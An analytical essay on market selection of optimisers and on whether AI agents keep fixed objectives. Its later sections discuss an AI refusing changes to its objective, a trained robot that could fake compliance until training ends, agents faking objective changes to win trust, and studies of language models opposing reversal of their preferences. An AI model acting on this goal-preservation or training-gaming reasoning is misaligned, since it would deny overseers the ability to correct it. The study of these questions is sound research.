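Even when only maximisers remain, the market may not settle at the textbook equilibrium. Suppose bakeries spend all their revenue on flour for the following year and have no other use for the money. A unit of flour costs 1 and makes a unit of bread, and the price of bread is $100/q^2$ when the bakeries sell $q$ units in total. Selling 10 units at a price of 1 would exactly pay for the next 10. But if the bakeries start with 5 units, they sell them at 4 each and can afford flour for 20. Those 20 sell for 0.25 each, which pays for 5, and the cycle repeats. Every bakery makes as much bread as its money allows, yet output never reaches 10. Blume and Easley prove that cycles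 and more irregular patterns can occur when prices are sensitive enough to output. They cite Tjalling Koopmans's older objection that economists who believe in profit maximisation because of selection should build their theories on selection instead.

When firms can raise money from investors, market selection depends on which investors survive. If all investors predict profits correctly, they never fund a badly run firm, so there are no such firms for the market to eliminate. Investors who predict wrongly may keep badly run firms in business until their own money runs out.

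### The objective that survives repeated bets

Suppose an investor can repeatedly bet any part of her wealth at even odds on an event with a 60% chance. Each unit she stakes returns 1.2 units on average. If she maximises expected wealth, she stakes everything every time. Her expected wealth then grows by 20% a bet, but only because she has a tiny chance of an enormous fortune. A single loss leaves her with nothing, and her chance of avoiding one is 0.6% over ten bets and about 1 in 27,000 over 20.

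If she stakes a fixed share $f$ instead, a win multiplies her wealth by $1+f$ and a loss by $1-f$. In a long series about 60% of the bets are wins, so her growth rate per bet approaches

$g(f) = 0.6\ln(1+f) + 0.4\ln(1-f)$

This is highest when $0.6/(1+f) = 0.4/(1-f)$, which gives $f = 0.2$ and growth of about 2% a bet.

| Share staked | Growth of expected wealth per bet | Long-run growth per bet | Wealth after 60 wins and 40 losses, starting from 1 |
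|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2% | 1.5% | 4.5 |
| 20% | 4% | 2.0% | 7.5 |
| 40% | 8% | −0.2% | 0.78 |
| 50% | 10% | −3.3% | 0.03 |
| 100% | 20% | ruin | 0 |

An investor who stakes everything and one who stakes a fifth can both be explicit optimisers with the same accurate model. The first maximises expected wealth and the second maximises the expected logarithm of wealth. The second investor doesn't have to calculate anything while betting, because "stake a fifth" is a rule of thumb, derived from a formula John Kelly published in 1956.

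Which objective appears to win can depend on how many people are betting and for how long. Suppose a million investors start with equal wealth and stake all of it on every bet, each betting on separate events. After 20 bets, about 37 of them have any money left, each with about a million times their original wealth. Together they hold about 38 million times one investor's starting wealth, compared with 2.2 million times for a million investors who each stake a fifth of their wealth on every bet. After 50 bets, almost certainly none of those who stake everything has any money left. If they had all bet on the same events, the first loss would have ruined all of them.

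The logarithmic objective doesn't protect an investor whose model is wrong. If her true chance of winning is 55% but she believes it is 60%, she stakes twice as much as she should and her wealth stops growing.

### When accurate beliefs ensure survival

An investor with accurate beliefs can likewise lose because of her objective. If she knows the chance of winning is 60% but maximises the expected square root of her wealth, she stakes about 38% of it, and it grows by only 0.1% a bet. Someone who wrongly believes the chance is 55%, but maximises the expected logarithm, stakes 10%, and their wealth grows by 1.5% a bet. Lawrence Blume and David Easley similarly argued in 1992 that, in a market where everyone saves the same fixed share of wealth, traders with accurate beliefs can lose out to less accurate traders whose attitude to risk is better suited to growth.

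Later models let traders decide how much to save as well as what to buy, and this changed the conclusion. In 2000, Alvaro Sandroni found that markets favour traders who predict accurately, whatever their attitudes to risk, if traders are equally patient and markets are complete. A market is complete when traders can buy a claim on every possible event at every date, such as a claim that pays 1 if it rains tomorrow. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, proved more generally that in complete markets only beliefs and discount factors determine who survives.

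*The Market Organism* (Blume and Easley, 2006) shows how this works in a simple market. Suppose it rains on 60% of days. Ana knows this, while Ben thinks the chance is 50%. Each day both spend 5% of their wealth and divide the rest between claims on rain and claims on dry weather in proportion to their beliefs, as maximising expected logarithmic utility requires. The price of a rain claim is the average of their beliefs, weighted by wealth, so it starts at 0.55 if they have equal wealth.

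Each wet day multiplies the ratio of Ana's wealth to Ben's by 0.6/0.5, or 1.2, and each dry day multiplies it by 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. These are the same multipliers as for the investor who stakes a fifth. After 100 days with 60 wet ones, Ana is 7.5 times as rich as Ben and the price has moved to 0.588. The shares of wealth change exactly as a Bayesian's confidence in the two beliefs would. But Ana need not be an optimiser, since a trader who put 60% into rain claims out of habit would do just as well.

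The general proof doesn't need logarithms. In a complete market, each trader arranges to consume more in the futures that he or she thinks likely. After $t$ days, the traders' marginal utilities (the value each places on a little more consumption) satisfy

$\dfrac{u_B'(c_B)}{u_A'(c_A)} = k\left(\dfrac{\beta_A}{\beta_B}\right)^{t}\dfrac{P_A}{P_B}$

where $c_A$ and $c_B$ are Ana's and Ben's consumption, $\beta_A$ and $\beta_B$ their discount factors, $P_A$ and $P_B$ the probabilities they gave in advance to the weather that actually occurred, and $k$ a constant. If they are equally patient, only the last ratio changes. After 1,000 days with 600 wet ones, it is more than 500 million. Total consumption is limited, so Ana's marginal utility can't fall towards zero. Ben's must therefore rise without limit, which means that his consumption shrinks to nothing.

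The proof assumes that marginal utility becomes infinite as consumption approaches zero, so no trader willingly risks having nothing in a future they think possible. The investor who stakes everything violates this assumption because she values each extra unit of wealth equally, however poor she is.

For markets where each day's event is independent of the last, Blume and Easley give each trader a survival index,

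$\log\beta - I$

where $I$ measures how far the trader's beliefs are from the truth. It is zero for Ana and about 0.02 for Ben. Anyone whose index is below the highest in the market vanishes. Ben can therefore make up for his mistake by being slightly more than 2% more patient. If Ana's discount factor is 0.95 and his is 0.97, he survives and she doesn't, and the price of a rain claim settles at 0.50.

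If nobody has accurate beliefs, the trader closest to the truth eventually holds almost all the wealth, and this can make prices less accurate. Suppose a trader who thinks the chance of rain is 65% replaces Ana. If she and Ben start with equal wealth, their errors largely cancel and the price is 0.575. She is closer to the truth than he is, so the price eventually settles at 0.65, further from the true 0.60 than the starting price.

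The survival theorem also covers traders who learn. A Bayesian survives against equally patient rivals if his prior allows for the truth, but among such Bayesians the market favours those with less to learn. A Bayesian who starts out treating every chance of rain from 0 to 1 as equally likely will eventually predict as well as Ana, but by then his early mistakes will have lost him wealth to her. With logarithmic utility and equal initial wealth, she is about eight times as rich as he is after 100 days, 60 of them wet, and about 81 times as rich after 10,000 days with the same proportion of wet days. A fixed rule that happens to be right can therefore beat optimal learning, although Ana's lead over the Bayesian grows much more slowly than her lead over Ben.

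### Missing markets and the influence of the losers

Blume and Easley show that these conclusions can fail when markets are incomplete, because traders with false beliefs may never have to bet on them. Suppose two farmers can invest only in their own land, which multiplies what they invest by 1.21 in a good year and 0.81 in a bad one. Both farms have the same good and bad years, which are equally common. One farmer knows the true odds, while the other thinks that 70% of years are good. Each has a discount factor of 0.95 and values consumption by its square root. The accurate farmer does best by reinvesting about 90% of her wealth each year. The optimist expects more from the land, so he reinvests about 98%, and his wealth grows by 8% a year relative to hers in both good and bad years.

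If the farmers could trade claims on good and bad years, the optimist would bet too much on good years and eventually lose almost everything to his neighbour. Without that market, his mistake only makes him save more, which has the same effect as patience. With different preferences, the same false belief could have made him save less, so incomplete markets don't favour error in general. Those preferences would have made no difference in a complete market.

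In 2006, Leonid Kogan, Stephen Ross, Jiang Wang and Mark Westerfield showed that irrational traders can significantly influence asset prices even when their share of wealth has become negligible. Price impact and survival are therefore separate questions, and an economist can't infer that prices are accurate merely from the fact that irrational traders eventually disappear.

More accurate traders may also be unable or unwilling to correct prices in the meantime. Bhui and colleagues point out that someone who bets against a mispriced asset can run out of money if the mispricing gets worse first. It may pay better to join the buying and sell before the price falls, which helps to create a bubble. They compare this to a game in which each player tries to guess two-thirds of the average guess. If everyone is rational and expects the others to be, all guess 0. But if a fifth of a large group always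 guess 50, the best guess for the others is about 14, because they have to allow for one another's response as well as for the naive players.

### Profit maximisers that go bankrupt

Dutta and Radner (1999), in *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis*, found that competition can eliminate profit maximisers even when their beliefs are accurate. In their model, a firm's earnings vary at random around a positive average. The firm adds them to its reserves, pays out what it chooses to its owners, and goes bankrupt if its reserves reach zero. They define profit as the expected value of all future payments to owners, discounted at the rate of interest, because a firm that maximised earnings instead would never pay its owners anything.

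Suppose a firm starts with reserves of 40 and earns 10 a year on average, with a standard deviation of 20, and the interest rate is 5%. A larger reserve protects it against a run of losses, but each addition protects it less than the one before. Above about 84, an extra unit is worth more to the owners if it is paid out than if the firm keeps it. The profit-maximising policy is therefore to pay out nothing below 84 and everything above it. Because reserves never exceed that level, the firm is certain to fail eventually, when a long enough run of losses uses them up.

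A more cautious firm might pay its owners 5 a year and keep the rest. Its reserves then tend to grow without limit. If its average earnings are $m$, its payments $w$, its initial reserves $y$ and the variance of its earnings $s$, its chance of surviving forever is

$1 - e^{-2(m-w)y/s}$

which comes to 63% here.

| | Profit maximiser | Cautious firm |
|---|---|---|
| Value of payments to owners | 149 | 73 |
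| Chance of surviving forever | 0 | 63% |

Investors would prefer the maximiser's payments, worth 149. But the cautious firm still offers payments worth 73 for an outlay of 40, so it can raise money if there aren't enough better offers to absorb everyone's savings. Dutta and Radner show that this can happen when firms differ in how productive they can be. The most productive firms can then satisfy investors without maximising profit. If anyone could copy the most productive firm instantly and without limit, investors would fund only profit maximisers.

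When new firms enter every year, the number of maximisers levels off while cautious survivors accumulate. Maximisers therefore eventually become a negligible fraction of all firms, but this could take a very long time. With the figures above, a maximiser lasts about 110 years on average. If ten maximisers and one cautious firm start each year, the number of maximisers will level off at about 1,100, and the firms that never fail would need more than 1,700 years to outnumber them. The model also assumes the economy stays the same throughout.

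Dutta and Radner acknowledge that takeovers could weaken their result. A firm with far more cash than it needs is an attractive target, and a buyer could replace its manager and pay out the surplus. Bankruptcy also isn't necessarily a defeat for the maximising firm's owners. Their firm doesn't last as long as the cautious one, but on average they receive payments worth about twice as much as the cautious firm's owners can expect, and they can invest the money in another firm.

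## Whether the objective should stay fixed

The firms and investors in these market models keep the same objective for as long as they last, whereas people often change what they want. The claim that an agent with an objective has reason to protect it is different from the claim that evolution, training or competition will produce agents with fixed objectives. The second claim needs its own argument, because the first doesn't explain why an agent would have an objective to protect.

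### Why an agent would protect its objective

*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) illustrates the case for protecting an objective from change with a machine whose only objective is to make paperclips. Suppose it can make 1,000 more, and someone offers to change its objective to making thumbtacks. The machine judges the offer by how many more paperclips would result, which is 1,000 if it refuses and none if it accepts, so it refuses. Accepting would score well under the new objective, but the machine makes the decision using its current one. The same reasoning applies to almost any objective.

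People sometimes welcome a change in what they want because they can judge it by their other desires. A smoker who also wants a long life may be glad to lose the craving. The argument for keeping an agent's objective fixed therefore applies to the objective as a whole, but not to every desire within it.

A machine that tracks its paperclips on an internal meter might stop making them and set the meter to its maximum. Miller and colleagues say that the machine's objective must have been a high reading all along, even though it appears to have changed. This explanation is consistent, but it makes the claim harder to test, because an observer can redescribe any apparent change of objective in the same way.

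### An agent at odds with itself

An agent whose objective keeps changing may waste effort undoing its own work. In a 2022 online debate, Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies risks from advanced AI, gave the example of Alice, who turns into a werewolf at every full moon. Human Alice keeps turning a switch on, and the werewolf keeps turning it off.

Suppose Alice's preferences change every day. On odd days she wants a lamp to be on at all times, including even days, and on even days she wants it off at all times. Each self gains 3 from each day the lamp is as it prefers and loses 1 whenever either of them flips the switch. The lamp is off at first. If the odd-day self turns it on, she gains 3 for that day and loses 2, because she flips the switch that day and the even-day self flips it back the next. Each flip is therefore worthwhile to the self that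 makes it.

| Over 100 days | Flips | Value to odd-day self | Value to even-day self |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each self flips the switch every day it is in charge | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| Lamp on for 50 days, then off for 50 | 2 | 148 | 148 |
| Odd-day self locks the lamp on, at a cost of 20 | 1 | 279 | −21 |

Both selves would do better by compromising than by struggling every day. But on day 51 the odd-day self is in charge and would rather leave the lamp on, so they need a way to bind themselves to the compromise. Either self would do better still by locking the switch before the other could. Bensinger expects a sufficiently capable agent to end up with a stable objective, because either one side wins or the two merge into an agent that pursues a compromise.

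How much Alice wastes depends on the penalty for undoing her work. With a penalty of 0.01 per flip, the daily struggle would be worth 149 to each self and the compromise 149.98, so neither would have much reason to arrange a deal. The conflict arises only because each self cares about the days when the other is in charge. Someone who wants a lamp on in the evening and off at bedtime flips it just as regularly. Her objective depends on the time of day, but turning the lamp off doesn't defeat the purpose of having turned it on.

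### The 2022 debate about fixed goals

The debate began when the blogger nostalgebraist asked why so many people assume that an advanced AI would have a single goal that determines which of its capacities it uses and that nothing it learns can change. Such a goal explains little of what the AI does well. An AI might play chess for prize money to spend on paperclips, but wanting paperclips doesn't help it choose a move. Humans became far more capable than other apes while continuing to change their goals. The blogger also pointed out that the argument for protecting a goal explains why a fixed goal would last, but not why an agent would have one in the first place.

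Bensinger answered that goals may start out unstable. Evolution, training or the agent's changes to itself would then make them more stable, because agents with stable goals tend to be better at steering the future.

Quintin Pope, who also took part in the debate, expects learning to produce many values instead, each active in some situations and all changing with experience. Such a system can have reason to add a value. Suppose someone lives by rules such as "don't steal" and "be kind", and has to choose between charities. Those rules offer little help, so she adopts the principle of doing the most good. Her older values limit the new one, so she doesn't steal for charity. But Pope also thinks that sufficiently intelligent values would negotiate a joint policy, and that the system would then act as though it had a single utility function.

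Pope and Bensinger therefore disagree less about how a very capable agent would end up behaving than about what would produce that behaviour. The difference still matters if the designers make a mistake. The commenter interstice suggested that a small error in a single explicit goal could destroy everything of value, while a society of humanlike minds that bargain might still reach a good result. This was an intuition that nobody in the debate tested.

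A follow-up post, *wrapper-minds are the enemy* (nostalgebraist, 2022), named agents with one fixed goal "wrapper-minds" and argued that values must be open to revision, as beliefs are. Donald Hobson replied that a changeable goal isn't necessarily humane, since an AI might want paperclips until it saw a walrus in a hat and then want staples. Vladimir Nesov argued that even AIs without fixed goals would probably build others that had them, because anything else would use the universe's resources inefficiently. Alex Turner doubted that consistent decisions require a wrapper-mind structure, and said that as far as he knew nobody had observed one in a trained system.

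### Can selection produce a fixed goal?

Later that year, Ruthenis (2022), in *In Defense of Wrapper-Minds*, tried to explain where a fixed goal would come from. The argument concerns any process that repeatedly adjusts an agent to improve its score. Natural selection is one, and another is gradient descent, which trains neural networks by many small corrections. Ruthenis accepts that rules of thumb are faster than explicit optimisation and often just as good in a familiar environment. The case for a fixed goal has four steps:

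1. If environments are varied enough, every set of rules and every substitute for the score will fail somewhere.
2. Each failure leads the process to correct the agent.
3. Only an agent that explicitly pursues the score will need no further correction.
4. When resources are scarce, any other goal is a distraction, so the process removes it.

Ruthenis doesn't expect a perfect result. Development may stop halfway, as it did in humans, and training may leave the agent with a goal that only resembles the score.

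A critic in the discussion objected that selection cannot distinguish an agent that wants the score from a clever agent that wants something correlated with it. Suppose engineers train three robots to deliver parcels, and a green light comes on after each delivery. One robot wants to deliver parcels, and another wants to see the light. The third has no overall goal and wants different things in different places, such as a clear path in a corridor and an empty tray at a door. If all three deliver every parcel, they receive the same score, so selection based only on scores cannot favour any of them. The robots would behave differently in a building where they could turn on the light by hand.

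The process can distinguish the robots if their designs affect their scores. If storing many separate desires uses up memory, the robot with one goal has an advantage, as the maximisers did in the externality games when each stored action carried a penalty. If planning towards a distant goal takes too long, the third robot may do better.

A defender of the argument could add training in buildings where the light is operated by hand. A simple light-seeking robot would fail there, and the engineers would correct it. But a cleverer one might realise that it would be corrected, and keep delivering parcels until the training ended. More varied training might also teach a robot exactly what the engineers reward without making it want that. The critic added that if Ruthenis blames every counterexample on insufficient variety, the claim becomes true by definition and no longer predicts anything.

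Ruthenis's next argument was that an agent in a rich enough world can't store a rule for every situation, so it needs a general ability to invent new rules. Training will improve this ability only when the invented rules raise the score, so it will tend to direct the ability towards raising the score. The critic accepted that a capable agent needs this ability, but not that a fixed goal must control it. People use the same planning skills for a dinner and a holiday without needing to see both as steps towards one final goal.

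The two agreed that a trained agent would probably care about things correlated with its score. They disagreed about whether further training would steadily bring what it cared about closer to the score before it became clever enough to resist correction. Humans are the only known case of selection producing general intelligence, and they have many desires instead of a single wish for offspring. This counts against the idea that intelligence requires one fixed goal. It doesn't refute Ruthenis, who treats humans as unfinished agents. But if any exception can be explained away as unfinished, the theory needs an independent way to recognise a finished agent.

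### Changing an objective to influence others

An agent can sometimes serve its present objective by giving it up. Miller and colleagues ask why a paperclip-making machine would need to do this, since it could adopt whatever behaviour produces more paperclips and keep its objective. They answer that others may respond to the objective itself, as rivals did to the firm that visibly enjoyed selling. For this to apply, how others treat the machine must matter to its objective, and they must be able to see at least part of that objective. An AI might make it visible by showing them its program code.

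For example, suppose a paperclip maker and a thumbtack maker are considering fighting over 100 tonnes of steel. Each has an even chance of winning, but the fight would destroy 40 tonnes, so each would get 30 tonnes on average. A promise to share doesn't help if either could seize all the steel later. But if both change their objectives to value paperclips and thumbtacks equally, and each can see that the other has changed, neither has a reason to attack, and they can use 50 tonnes for each product. That is 20 tonnes more for paperclips than the paperclip maker could expect from fighting, so the change is an improvement even by its old objective.

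The change also affects how the machine judges later offers. Miller and colleagues imagine that the pair meets a powerful machine whose objective favours thumbtacks and penalises paperclips, and which demands that they adopt the same objective. Suppose that refusing means a war that would leave enough resources to make 40 tonnes of each product, while agreeing allows the three to make 150 tonnes of thumbtacks and no paperclips. A machine that values both products equally prefers 150 tonnes to 80, so it agrees. Each change looked like an improvement when the machine made it, but together they leave no paperclips, which is worse by its original objective than the first war.

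The paperclip maker could have prevented this by also making itself refuse any later change that conflicted with its original objective. But its partner might then trust it less, since part of the old objective would still control how it could change.

An agent can also gain in bargaining by changing its objective, much as the house buyer gained from his contract. But becoming unable to lie can leave an agent worse off. Suppose an agent defends a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. Attackers leave a strong castle alone and destroy a weak one, in which case the defender loses 10. If they can't tell which it is, they raid the fields, and the defender loses 3. A defender known to be able to lie can't convince anyone that the castle is strong, so it always loses 3. One that can't lie will announce a strong castle, but its silence reveals a weak one, so it loses 5 on average.

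As with the firms, an agent would gain even more by faking the change, so others will look for a hidden mechanism that restores the old objective. Their suspicion makes even a sincere change less valuable. Miller and colleagues expect an agent far stronger than all others to keep its objective, because it has nothing to gain from their trust. They think intense competition might lead agents to give up almost everything they originally wanted and converge on whatever objective attracts the best allies. Their examples show that such changes can be rational, but not how often real agents would face the conditions that make them so.

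### How consistent language models are

Researchers have begun to measure whether language models have anything like a stable objective. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot. They checked for cycles, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Random choices would form a cycle in a quarter of all triples, but the largest models' choices did so in fewer than 1%. When the models answered questions in their own words, the largest chose the option with the highest estimated utility just over 60% of the time.

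Choosing between pairs had no consequences for these models. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) made 20 models carry out the tasks they chose, and again found fewer cycles in more capable models. Several models also tended strongly to pick an option because of its position in the question, and the researchers removed this effect statistically when they estimated preferences.

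Consistent choices don't show that an agent works to bring about what it chooses. If a program always picks the option whose name comes first in the alphabet, its choices never form a cycle and a utility function fits them perfectly. But the program maximises utility only in the as-if sense, because it doesn't act to bring about any outcome. Mazeika and colleagues also show that they can predict a model's preferences from its internal activity, which is evidence that the model represents something like a ranking, but not that the ranking guides what it does elsewhere.

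In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether seven models write better when an outcome they prefer is at stake. They estimated each model's ranking of outcomes, which correctly predicted 94% of its choices between pairs not used in the estimate. They then asked each model to write essays, translations and other texts for a competition, and told it that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its text won. Judges who didn't know which outcome was at stake preferred the text written for the higher-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. Texts written after an explicit appeal to try hard won 76.8% of comparisons with texts written without one, so the models could produce better work. Their rankings were consistent but did not motivate them in these tasks.

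Consistency in one kind of question may not extend to another. If a traveller would pay $200 for one hotel room and $150 for another, she should be willing to pay $50 to swap the second for the first. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) asked six models for such figures about flights, apartments and hotels, and found large inconsistencies that no single utility function could reproduce. But the models were judging what other people wanted, so this is only indirect evidence about any objective of their own.

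In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) studied mistakes instead of preferences. They usually gave a model the same task at least 30 times and divided its error into bias (from consistently wrong answers) and variance (from answers that differed between attempts). Variance made up a larger share of the error when models reasoned for longer or took more actions. In one model family, larger models' errors were more consistent on easy questions and less consistent on the hardest, although the trend on the hardest questions was noisy.

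Variance can make up a larger share of a model's error even as the model becomes less erratic overall. If squared bias falls from 9 to 1 and variance falls from 9 to 4, variance's share rises from 50% to 80%. Hägele and colleagues also used tasks with known right answers, so their results cover how models fail at an assigned task but can't rule out a hidden goal that appears only in other situations. Variable behaviour also doesn't prove that an agent has no objective, since a chess player who badly wants to win may blunder differently in every game.

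Hägele and colleagues argue that fixed objectives should be hard to instil, because systems that optimise a fixed quantity are a vanishingly small fraction of all possible systems. But the same is true of systems that play perfect chess, and training can still produce very good chess players. A design's rarity among possible systems therefore matters less than whether training rewards steps towards it.

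Mazeika and colleagues also asked models to rate futures in which some of the models' own preferences had reversed. Larger models were more opposed to reversals of their strongest preferences, as one would expect from the argument for protecting an objective. But rating an imagined future is very different from resisting a change, and Mazeika and colleagues do not claim that the models actively resist changes to their preferences.
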